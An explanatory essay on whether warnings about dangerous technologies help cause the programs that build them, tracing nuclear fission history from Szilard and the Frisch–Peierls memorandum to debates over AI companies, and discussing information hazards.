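# How warnings about a dangerous technology become programs to build it

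## Warnings, programs and the four pathways between them

People who warn that a technology is dangerous have sometimes helped start the work of building it. The best-known example is Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany for England in 1933. That September, he realized that an element that released more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed might make a nuclear chain reaction possible, and with it an atomic bomb. He feared the idea from the start. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard patented it to control its use, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1939 tried to get physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold their results on uranium. The attempt failed that April, and by August he was helping Albert Einstein draft a letter urging President Franklin Roosevelt to support uranium research. Szilard went on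 to help build the first nuclear reactor. According to the US Department of Energy's online biography, *Leo Szilard*, when the reactor ran in December 1942, he told his colleague Enrico Fermi that it would go down as a "black day in the history of mankind".

Szilard's fear stayed the same, but in about four months he went from advising silence to advising government support. Germ weapons, computer networks and artificial intelligence (AI) have again raised the question of whether warnings like his cause the thing they warn of, and by what route.

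### Warnings, research and programs

A *warning* is a statement that a technology not yet built or not yet widespread could do great harm. It can be public, like a newspaper article, or private, like a remark to a colleague, and the speaker need not want the technology stopped. Einstein's letter was both a warning and a request for help with the research.

A *program* is an organized, funded effort to build the technology, by a state, a company or another group. Szilard's own experiment of March 1939 falls well short of one: he borrowed $2,000, rented some radium and worked as a guest in a laboratory at Columbia University. The Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the bomb, clearly qualifies. In its peak year it took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022). The steps between the two are harder to classify. Roosevelt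 formed a committee on uranium in October 1939, but its first spending, the following February, was $6,000. In October 1941 he told his science adviser Vannevar Bush to move as fast as possible on research, though not yet on production. Both dates come from the official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010). Someone who dates the American program from 1939 rather than 1941 will give Einstein's letter more credit for it.

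*Enabling research* means findings that bring the technology closer to being built, whatever the researchers intended. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published their observation of a new element, neptunium. This was the first step towards plutonium, a bomb material, but according to Weart they did not see the connection.

A research paper that reports only how nature behaves can have the same effect as a warning, because readers can work out the consequences and write warnings of their own. On 22 April 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot and two collaborators published an estimate that a uranium nucleus gives off between three and four neutrons when it splits. They were thinking mainly of industrial power and thought a bomb was many years off, if it ever came. In Britain, George Thomson read their note and decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg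 Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the publication precipitated officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. To avoid this effect, Joliot's team would have had to withhold the estimate itself, since they had not mentioned any dangers.

### The four pathways

A pathway is a causal route from a warning to a program. The four that matter here differ in who has to be convinced and of what.

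A *feasibility signal* works only if a possible builder comes to believe that the technology can be built, or built more cheaply than he had thought. The clearest wartime case is a British report of July 1941 by a group of scientists code-named MAUD. They estimated that ten kilograms of a rare form of uranium would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. American reviewers had just told Bush that they could promise no immediate applications. Gosling credits the British report with helping the American effort "turn the corner".

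*Rival fear* requires someone who can order or fund a program to believe that an opponent is building the technology or soon will. Even a false belief can lead to a program. Belfield argues that the Manhattan Project scientists were racing a German project that the German leadership had decided in 1942 not to pursue on a comparable scale.

*Better-us-than-them reasoning* requires the warners themselves to believe that someone will build the technology whatever they do, and that they would handle it more safely than whoever else might build it first. Unlike rival fear, it doesn't need an enemy, since the other builder can be a careless competitor in the same city. The two are easy to confuse because in 1939 Hitler was both the feared rival and the worst possible owner. Warners who can raise money themselves also don't need a patron. Belfield worried about something close to this in AI. He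 thought people working on AI safety might one day become convinced that an unsafe opponent was near to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and would then join a sprint to build it.

*State patronage* requires the warners to think that they need a government's money, authority or protection, and officials to think the matter serious enough to grant it. The two sides may have different kinds of help in mind. Szilard wrote in his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, that he and his friends had wanted official recognition from Roosevelt's committee so that private donors would pay for the experiments. The offer of federal money came up at the meeting through what he called "a comedy of errors".

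The pathways can also form a chain, and the story of 1939 can be told that way. Joliot's team publishes its results, a feasibility signal to physicists in Germany. Those physicists write to their ministries and get official backing (state patronage). Refugees in America notice German interest in uranium, and rival fear takes hold. So in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) cites Joliot's results as a reason to take chain reactions seriously, and ends by telling Roosevelt that Germany has stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. Roosevelt's committee then supports the refugees' own work, and people who had wanted to keep the subject quiet end up building a reactor.

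The link between the French paper and Szilard's fear of a rival is weaker than it looks. By his own account, he feared a German bomb in January 1939, as soon as he heard that uranium could be split. Joliot had not yet published anything, and Germany had no program. The French paper may have strengthened his fear, but it did not create it. In any chain like this, some steps would have happened without the one before.

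### The physics of fission

The nuclear case turns on a few physical quantities, and on who knew them when.

An atomic nucleus consists of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. The number of protons determines the element. Atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons are its isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, where the number in each name is the total of protons and neutrons. Because neutrons have no charge, the nucleus does not repel them, and from 1934 physicists bombarded one element after another with neutrons.

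In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded in this way turned partly into barium, a much lighter element. The nucleus had split in two. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had escaped to Sweden, worked out the energy released with her nephew Otto Frisch. The fragments weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass $m$ becomes energy by Einstein's formula $E = mc^2$. Frisch called the process *fission*. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's official account of the bomb project, that fission of every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 would release as much energy as about 20,000 short tons of TNT.

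Each fission also releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, and these can split more nuclei in a *chain reaction*. If each fission leads on average to $k$ more, a single fission has led to $k^n$ after $n$ generations. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1, runs steadily if $k$ is exactly 1, and grows if $k$ is above 1. With $k = 2$, splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 takes about eighty generations.

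Releasing 2.5 neutrons does not guarantee that $k$ reaches 1, because some neutrons cause no further fission. Smyth describes a competition among four outcomes: a neutron can escape from the material, uranium can absorb it without splitting, an impurity can absorb it, or it can cause a fission. Neutrons escape through the surface, which for a sphere grows with the square of the radius, while fission happens throughout the volume, which grows with the cube, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The *critical mass* is the amount at which the neutrons produced balance those lost. In 1939 hardly anyone had considered separating uranium-235 in quantity, and physicists who imagined a bomb at all imagined tons of natural uranium. Einstein suggested to Roosevelt that it might have to travel by boat. In 1940 the usual guesses for a uranium-235 bomb ranged from one to a hundred kilograms.

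A reactor running on natural uranium must also slow its neutrons. Fission releases fast neutrons, but uranium-235 splits most readily when slow ones hit it, and at speeds in between, the far more plentiful uranium-238 tends to absorb them without splitting. The reactor therefore needs a *moderator*, a material of light atoms placed between lumps of uranium. Neutrons leave the uranium, lose speed by colliding with the light atoms, and re-enter it slow. The moderator must absorb almost no neutrons, which rules out lithium and boron, and helium is awkward to use because it is a gas. That left ordinary hydrogen, heavy hydrogen (deuterium), beryllium and carbon. Fermi and Szilard proposed graphite, a form of carbon. American industry made hundreds of tons of graphite a year, but never pure enough for the reaction, which could tolerate at most a few parts per million of many impurities.

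A bomb needs a chain reaction with fast neutrons in concentrated uranium-235 or in plutonium, because a reaction that relies on slow neutrons builds up so slowly that the material would blow itself apart before much of it had split. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to uranium-238 and almost the same weight, so separating the two is slow and very expensive. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. Since plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it. Louis Turner, at Princeton, predicted most of this in May 1940, though he did not realize that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Until then, a physicist could reasonably believe that working on a reactor for industrial power had little to do with weapons.

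Learning how to make an atomic bomb took several discoveries, and Weart lists the main ones. He reports that scientists had published the findings on fission and its neutrons by the spring of 1939. Three other results stayed unpublished in 1940, by his account: carbon's suitability as a moderator, Turner's prediction, and the calculation that a critical mass of uranium-235 was attainable. A would-be builder could therefore know some of the steps without knowing the rest.

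### The episodes, and the problem of cause

Five episodes supply most of the evidence on whether warnings lead to programs:

- 1939–1945, nuclear fission: physicists alert the British, German and American governments, and the United States builds the bomb.
- Between the world wars and again after 1972, germ weapons: governments that suspect one another of preparing for biological war start or expand programs of their own.
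- Since 1983, computer security: experts and officials warn of attacks through computer networks, and security agencies seek authority over the defense.
- 2011–2012, flu viruses: two laboratories make bird flu spread between ferrets, and scientists and officials argue over whether to publish the methods.
- Since 2000, AI: people alarmed by the prospect of AGI write, organize, advise governments and, in some cases, found or fund companies to build it.

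In each of them a warning came before at least some of the building, but that order alone does not show that the warning caused it. The American bomb followed Einstein's letter, which the Nuclear Museum calls "vital" in its online history of the letter. MIRI's *New report* gives the letter a smaller role. It summarizes Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In her reading, the letter did prompt Roosevelt's committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American work. The timing partly supports her. Szilard recalled that no experiment on the possibility of a chain reaction was under way in the United States between June 1939 and April 1940, a period that includes the letter, the committee's first meeting and the promise of funds.

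To show that a warning caused a program rather than only preceding it, a historian has to know what the people who decided had read, what reasons they gave at the time, whether the program changed pace when the warning reached them, and what would have happened without it. The last question is hard to answer when several causes were each enough for the outcome, so that removing one changes little. Historians and philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In April 1939, for example, Joos wrote to one German ministry about uranium while Harteck and Groth independently wrote to another, so the government would still have heard about uranium if one of the letters had not been sent. The discovery that fission releases neutrons was also overdetermined. Two teams at Columbia and one in Paris had all detected the neutrons by the middle of March 1939, so silence from any one of them would have delayed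 the news by only a few weeks.

A warning can still matter when a technology would have been built anyway, if it changes when that happens. Belfield thinks it plausible that the scientists' advocacy and their work on the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. His estimate rests on a judgment that the United States would not have spent so heavily without them, or in peacetime, which no document can confirm.

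## Four views of what warnings do

Belfield's estimate of a decade is part of a wider disagreement about what warnings do. People who have studied the same letters and committees, and more recently the history of AI companies, hold four views. Some think warnings help bring about what they warn of. Others think warnings make little difference, because programs have other causes. A third group defends the warners who went on to build the technology. A fourth thinks talk of danger mostly moves money and authority to the people who start such talk or adopt it.

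### Warnings help cause what they warn of

Belfield makes the case in *Are you really in a race?* by pairing Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In the late 1950s Ellsberg worked on closing the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. Both men dreaded nuclear war, and both joined the American effort because they believed a totalitarian enemy was ahead. Put generally, the argument runs:

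1. A crash program needs experts twice, first to persuade a patron that the technology is possible and urgent, and then to do the work.
2. Experts who would otherwise stay away take part because they believe the danger is near, usually because they think a rival is ahead.
3. Without their advocacy and their labor, the patron would have spent less or started later.
4. So the warnings made the technology come sooner.

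The second premise is partly psychological. Ellsberg recalled that he and a colleague, both in their late twenties, never joined RAND's generous retirement plan because neither expected to live to collect on it. Belfield has heard people who worry about AI say the same about their pensions. Someone who thinks this way will work extremely hard on whatever seems likely to help, including building the weapon.

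Belfield thinks how dangerous a technology is can also depend on when it arrives. He speculates that international control of nuclear weapons might have had a better chance if the bomb had come only after Stalin's death in March 1953.

If he is right, decision-makers should have cited the warnings, spending should have risen soon after the warnings reached them, and the people who gave the warnings should have joined the programs' staff. Programs should also slow down where experts refuse to help. As an example, Belfield says AI researchers' opposition to working on lethal autonomous weapons has meaningfully slowed the American effort, though he gives no measure of the delay.

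One reader objected that both of the essay's main cases involve overestimated rivals, and that it mentions underestimates only briefly. American intelligence, for example, expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build its first bomb. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale and made no claim about which mistake is more common. His cases therefore support the claim that warnings can speed up a program, but they don't show how often this happens.

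Critics have made the same charge against the AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers, writers and donors who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) describes people who warn of human extinction as some of the industry's biggest champions. A February 2023 post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also supports the charge. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AGI could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind, an older AGI company, to get funding, and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about the decision to start OpenAI. But Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the post, interprets it as a counterattack, because two months earlier Yudkowsky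 had come close to blaming Altman and his peers for the coming end of humanity.

### Programs have other causes

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks popular accounts give Einstein and Szilard far too much credit. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), he doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed much without their letter. The Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into fission, so he expects that another part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. Roosevelt's committee only paid for experiments to find out whether bombs or reactors were feasible.

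Like Gosling, he treats the British report of 1941 as the turning point, but he adds that it nearly went astray because the chairman of the American committee did not share it. A British emissary came to the United States to find out what had happened to the report, and persuaded Bush and several other scientific administrators that its conclusions were right. Bush then took control of fission research away from the committee.

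Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who run the AI company Mechanize, make a much broader argument about technology in general. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Applied to warnings, the argument is:

1. Once the prerequisites for a technology exist, several groups tend to reach it at about the same time.
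2. If it offers a large military or commercial advantage, someone will pay for it.
3. Neither the prerequisites nor the advantage depends on whether anyone has called the technology dangerous.
4. So taking away a warning changes little about whether the technology arrives, or when.

For the first premise they cite simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Their example from AI is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model had existed only since about 2020. For the second premise they cite failed restrictions, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and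 the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but answer that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that if one AI company stopped, its employees would leave for competitors, its investors would sue, and China would carry on.

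On this view, teams that never heard a warning should start at about the same time as teams that did, and budgets should follow experimental results, equipment prices and the outbreak of wars.

The argument has gaps in both its nuclear and its AI versions. A warning also contributed to the British report, because Thomson had alerted his government after reading Joliot's paper. Wellerstein grants that Szilard's campaign for secrecy, though it failed, "primed the other physicists for thinking about weapons". So he makes a good case against the importance of one letter, but a weaker one against the importance of warnings in general. He also acknowledges that his counterfactual is speculative.

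The short delay between the computing power for GPT-4 and the model itself is poor evidence that warnings made no difference, because OpenAI trained the model and Altman says a man famous for his warnings helped bring OpenAI about. Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, and presumably people can hurry one too. The Cosmos Institute replies that people have steered technology before, and that a belief in inevitability conveniently excuses anyone who chooses to speed up a harmful technology. Barnett and his co-founders have a stake in the answer, since their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers.

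### Building first can be the right response

The refugee physicists of 1939 could have replied to Belfield that they had little choice. Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, reconstructs their reasoning. German scientists had discovered fission, nobody had grounds to think Germany would fall behind, and even a temporary German monopoly on the bomb might have let Hitler win the war. The general argument is:

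1. The warning is true, so the technology is feasible and could do enormous harm.
2. Someone worse may build it, and the warners can't stop them by keeping quiet or by asking.
3. The harm depends heavily on who gets it first.
4. If the warners build it, they will keep enough control to prevent much of that harm.
5. So they should build it, even if this makes it come sooner.

The warners don't have to be sure that the rival exists. Let $p$ be the chance that a rival gets there first if the warners hold back, $b$ the fraction of that chance which their own program removes, $H$ the harm a rival's monopoly would do, and $C$ the harm done by the warners' program, including the harm of bringing the technology forward. Building reduces the expected harm when

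$$p \times b \times H > C.$$

If $p$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.5, then $H$ has to be more than twenty times $C$. A refugee from Hitler could easily have thought that $H$ was that large. Another reader of Belfield's essay made this point without the algebra, arguing that an uncertain government should weigh the possible outcomes and that skepticism about the enemy is not always sensible. Belfield agreed, at least about the early years of the war.

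Under this inequality, the argument stops working if news arrives that the rival has given up, because $p$ falls towards zero while $C$ stays the same. People who really were reasoning this way should therefore look hard for evidence about the rival, bargain for a say in how the technology is used, and leave when the reason for building it has gone. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in the autumn of 1944 that Germany had no bomb program to deter. According to Ellsberg, he was the only scientist who resigned for that reason.

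In AI the feared rival has often been another company. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that Altman may have preferred OpenAI to DeepMind because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which offered some protection against a few owners keeping all the gains. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which they presented as even more safety-conscious. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and Anthropic for a similar reason. He thought AI was a threat, and told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*).

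The third premise is harder to defend for AGI than it was for the bomb. The owner of a nuclear weapon controls how it is used, so it mattered a great deal whether the owner was Hitler. Many people who warn about AGI fear that nobody will be able to control it. If they are right, a careful company's system could do about as much damage as a careless one's, and $H$ would not be much larger than $C$. The founders need to believe that careful builders could make the technology itself safer, as well as use it better.

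### Warnings move money and authority

Scholars of international relations use the word *securitization* for the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. They ask who gets to take those measures, and what they gain. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, ask a similar question about AI in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender calls doomerism "another kind of AI hype". Optimists and pessimists both say that AI is imminent and inevitable, she argues, and differ only on whether it will save everyone or kill everyone. The argument, which covers the sincere and the cynical alike, is:

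1. To say that a technology could destroy humanity is also to say that it is extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors pay for power, and officials defer to people who seem to understand it.
3. The people who issue or adopt the warnings are often well placed to receive the money or the authority.
4. So the warnings strengthen them, and draw attention away from harms they are already causing.

If so, funding and new powers would follow warnings, the proposed remedies would leave the warners in charge, and companies would say more about future catastrophe than about present damage. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarms belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and distract from environmental destruction and exploited labor. She and Hanna also doubt that the warners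 act as if they believe their own warnings. Eye magazine quotes a passage from the book in which they say that people worried about humanity's future ought to be campaigning to cut carbon emissions, but are instead rushing to build larger models that use more energy.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) examines an alarming anecdote in the system card for GPT-4, a document in which OpenAI described the model's training and failures. OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions people had used to help the model. The article suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because fear is excellent advertising. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies avoid regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. He contrasts them with the tobacco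 companies, which from 1953 answered evidence of harm by calling for more research.

The New Republic relies on the size and timing of a funding round. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and seventeen days later the company raised $30 billion. This argument has the same weakness as dating the bomb from Einstein's letter. Investors putting in that much had probably begun negotiating before the essay appeared, and they could base their decision on Anthropic's products and sales.

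Other evidence suggests that warnings can be bad for business. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, by the journalist behind the *Obsolete* newsletter, answers the promotion theory by arguing that most executives at the large technology companies play down or dismiss the risk of extinction. If fear sold AI, more of them would presumably use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that almost every version of the companies' pitch sounds suspicious to Americans, and that the obvious response to a warning is to ask why the company is racing to build the technology. In an August 2026 reply to critics, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei wrote that some people wanted Anthropic to run a marketing campaign with a positive spin. They evidently thought its gloomy messages were losing it support. Warnings may still impress investors while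 putting off everyone else, but that is a narrower claim than Bender and Hanna's.

The claim can also become impossible to test. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute read even this as an attempt to manufacture trust through fear. If boasts and calls to slow down both count as promotion, no statement by a company could count against the claim, so what the company gives up would be better evidence.

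### Which views fit together

Belfield believes that the physicists' advocacy sped up the development of nuclear weapons, and also that the physicists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they could have known at the time. These views are consistent because the first is about what the physicists' actions led to, while the second judges a choice they made under uncertainty. A founder of an AI company could likewise admit to having sped up AI and still defend the decision.

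Belfield and Wellerstein disagree less than they seem to. Wellerstein is talking about one letter and one committee, while Belfield includes everything the scientists did to promote the bomb and then build it. Someone could accept that the letter changed almost nothing and still think there would have been no bomb in 1945 without the physicists.

The case for building first often relies on the argument that programs have causes other than warnings, because its second premise is that someone will build the technology anyway. But taking that argument too far weakens the case, because a careful builder has nothing to contribute if competition and physics determine how the technology turns out as well as when it arrives.

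Bender and Hanna's argument is compatible with Belfield's, because talk of danger can attract money that pays for building AI. But it is hard to reconcile with the case for building first. Bender and Hanna think the companies' claims about AI's power are overblown, and they reject the idea that its arrival is inevitable, so they see no true warning for the founders to respond to.

### Six disputed questions

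- *Did the warning carry news?* A warning without news gives no feasibility signal. Wellerstein reads Szilard's patent of 1934 partly as an attempt to get the British authorities to fund research. They did not, and at that date nobody knew of a nuclear reaction that would do what the patent required. An official who learns nothing technical from a warning may still take fright at it.
- *Could silence have held?* If every laboratory could have kept quiet, the people who spoke up gave something away. If one refusal was enough to break the silence, they gave away much less, and the argument for building first gets stronger.
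- *Was the rival real?* Belfield's causal claim survives either answer, but a real rival would mean that the program also prevented something.
- *Did joining bring control?* The case for building first fails if the warners supply the skill or the money and someone else makes the decisions. Tallinn has come to think that his own attempt went this way. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining that people who were privately concerned avoided any public step that would address the problem.
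- *Who gained power?* Money and authority may have gone to the warners, to their patrons, or to agencies and companies that took up the warning later. Gains by the warners don't prove that they were insincere, since a sincere warner who gets a hearing will often get a budget as well.
- *How much sooner did the technology come?* If the answer is a few months, Wellerstein is close to right and the builders did little harm by hurrying. If it is many years, they need a much better reason for having built, such as a rival who would otherwise have got there first.

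## Whether a warning tells builders something they did not know

Many warnings give no feasibility signal, because a possible builder already knows as much as the speaker or has no reason to trust him.

### A builder's calculation

Suppose a builder starts work when the chance of success $p$, multiplied by the value of the prize $V$, exceeds the cost $C$:

$$p \times V > C.$$

In an invented example, the prize is worth 1 billion dollars and an attempt costs 50 million. The builder thinks there is a 4 percent chance that the laws of nature allow the device and, if they do, a 50 percent chance that he can make it work. So $p$ is 0.02, the expected prize is 20 million dollars, less than the cost of an attempt, and he does nothing.

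Then an eminent physicist warns in public that the device could destroy a city. The builder estimates a 60 percent chance that the physicist would say this if the device were feasible, and a 10 percent chance if it were not. The warning is six times as likely in the first case, so it multiplies the odds of feasibility by six. They rise from 4:96 to 24:96, a 20 percent chance. Now $p$ is 0.1 and the expected prize is 100 million dollars, so he starts, although the physicist has given him no design and he has learned only that someone competent takes the device seriously.

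If the same warning comes from a novelist who would have written it whether or not the device could work, it gives a builder no reason to change the estimated odds. A second physicist who merely repeats the first hardly changes them either. A builder who first gave the device one chance in ten thousand of working would still have an expected prize of only about 300,000 dollars after hearing the eminent physicist. Such warnings matter most to builders who are already close to starting.

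A warning can also save a builder from having to search. Suppose a group has ten candidate weapons and knows that one of them works, but not which. Testing a candidate costs 10 million dollars, building the right one costs another 20 million, and a working weapon is worth 60 million to the group. On average the group would need between five and six tests, so the effort would cost about 75 million dollars, more than the weapon is worth. If an enemy keeps warning publicly about the right candidate, the group can test that one first and finish for 30 million.

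### Four types of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the title term for risks that arise from spreading true information. Four of the types he distinguishes are relevant to warnings.

A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Such data mostly make a builder's work easier. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He also includes the mere demonstration that something is possible, so most feasibility signals are idea hazards.

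An *attention hazard* arises when someone singles out known facts as important. There are countless ways to do harm, so people who publicly discuss their own side's greatest weakness save an enemy some of the work of finding it. The same thing can happen without an enemy. If Altman is right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding, Yudkowsky may have done so by drawing investors' attention to an idea that was never secret.

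A *signaling hazard*, unlike a feasibility signal, arises when words or actions reveal a hidden quality of the person behind them. Bostrom mentions academics who avoid subjects popular with cranks because they would look like cranks themselves. A warning can also reveal fear, as when a government talks constantly about one kind of attack and so shows its enemies where it feels weak.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out false information, but builders act on what they believe, and even a wrong estimate can lead them to start a program.

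### Talk of an atomic bomb before 1940

People warned about atomic explosives for decades before 1939, but no government started a bomb program in response. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had studied radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", perhaps waiting only for a detonator. In a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells, atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. In 1927 the bishop of Ripon jokingly suggested that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. The historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens collected many such statements in *Nuclear Fission* (1986).

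Soddy knew that atoms held a great deal of energy, because radioactive substances gave it off, but he admitted that nobody knew how to release it at will. Even an official who believed his warning would have had nothing to fund. In 1933 Rutherford dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". His remark may have had more effect than the warnings, because it bothered Szilard so much that he started thinking about chain reactions.

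Fission supplied the missing mechanism, and the press noticed quickly. On 11 February 1939 the magazine *Science News Letter* apparently became the first publication to connect fission with explosives, while telling readers to discount prophecies that the experiments would blow up the world. At the end of April the American Physical Society met in Washington, where Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy a laboratory's surroundings for miles. Wendell Furry of Harvard agreed that a lump a yard across would "tear a very large hole in the landscape". A week later William Laurence of the *New York Times* described a crater reaching from New York halfway to Philadelphia. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939, scientist or layman, could have known that such weapons were conceivable.

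Most physicists still thought atomic bombs impractical. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton in April 1939 that making one would take the efforts of an entire country. Officials who heard about the possibility reacted mildly. In March Fermi had described the Columbia experiments to American naval and army officers. The navy was more interested in an engine that would let submarines stay under water, and offered $1,500 towards the research.

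An official would therefore have learned very little from another warning that uranium might explode. He was more likely to act on a measurement that bore on how hard a bomb would be to build, like the French count of neutrons that had prompted scientists in Germany and Britain to write to their governments. The novelist C. P. Snow, who edited the magazine *Discovery*, wrote just before the war that building the bomb raised no ethical problem because there was no secret. The general idea was indeed no secret, but nobody had yet published a good estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need.

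### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at the University of Birmingham, came close to that number in June 1939, when he wrote a paper on how to calculate a critical mass. He recalled that the mathematics was not very deep, but he hesitated to publish because he "didn't want to draw unnecessary attention to something as delicate as that". He went ahead once he was satisfied that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to sustain a chain reaction and that separating enough uranium-235 was improbable. According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), his paper gave formulas without numbers because physicists had only rough values for the quantities in them.

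Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham, asked Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. They put rough numbers into the formula. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimeters on average before hitting a nucleus. The radius of a sphere of critical mass came out at 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 centimeters. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter, the mass of such a sphere is

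$$\frac{4}{3}\pi \times 2.1^3 \times 15 \approx 580 \text{ grams},$$

which they gave as 600. This is a lump about the size of a golf ball. They suggested roughly one kilogram for a bomb. Furry's lump a yard across would have weighed about six metric tons at the same density.

*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (Reed, 2024) gives the modern value of the critical mass as about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times Frisch and Peierls's figure. They had overestimated the fission cross section, the effective size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron, and so they made the distance between collisions too short. Because the mass depends on the cube of that distance, a distance four times too short gives a mass sixty-four times too small. The error also made the work look much quicker, since the plant they sketched would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for a one-kilogram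 bomb in ten days, but would need about fifteen months to produce the true critical mass. An airplane could still carry 46 kilograms, however, and Reed judges their analysis "fundamentally sound" even though the estimate was "far too low".

The memorandum was a warning as well as an estimate. Frisch and Peierls thought Germany might already be developing the weapon. They wrote that no shelter would protect people from it on a large scale, so the best reply was the threat of a similar bomb, and Britain should start production as soon as possible even if it never meant to attack with one. They also saw that their warning could help Germany, and they urged secrecy because "any rumour about the connection between uranium separation and a super-bomb" might start a German scientist thinking along the right lines. American newspapers had been printing stories about that connection since the previous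 spring, so the real secret was the memorandum's estimate.

The memorandum had a much clearer effect than Einstein's letter. By the autumn of 1939 British uranium research was in danger of ending. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Frederick Lindemann, who advised Winston Churchill, both thought a bomb could not be made. The memorandum went to Tizard, who asked George Thomson to form a committee, which produced the MAUD report of 1941. Reed says the memorandum triggered the British program, and Badash and colleagues say it revived the British work.

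The Frisch-Peierls memorandum contained both a feasibility estimate and an appeal to fear of a German bomb, so it is hard to say which moved Tizard. The estimate is more likely, because it told him something new, that a bomb would need only a kilogram of uranium. He already knew of the danger of a German bomb, since Britain had been at war with Germany for months and Thomson had raised the subject of uranium the year before.

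### Al-Qaeda and its enemy's worries

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, head of the group's military committee, about a book he had been reading on biological weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he wrote, kept worrying aloud that people could easily make them from materials anyone could get.

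René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American secretary of defense, who had gone on television in November 1997 with a bag of sugar to show how small an amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. The message came from one of two computers that an American journalist bought in Kabul after the invasion of Afghanistan. The seller claimed they had been stolen from Atif's office.

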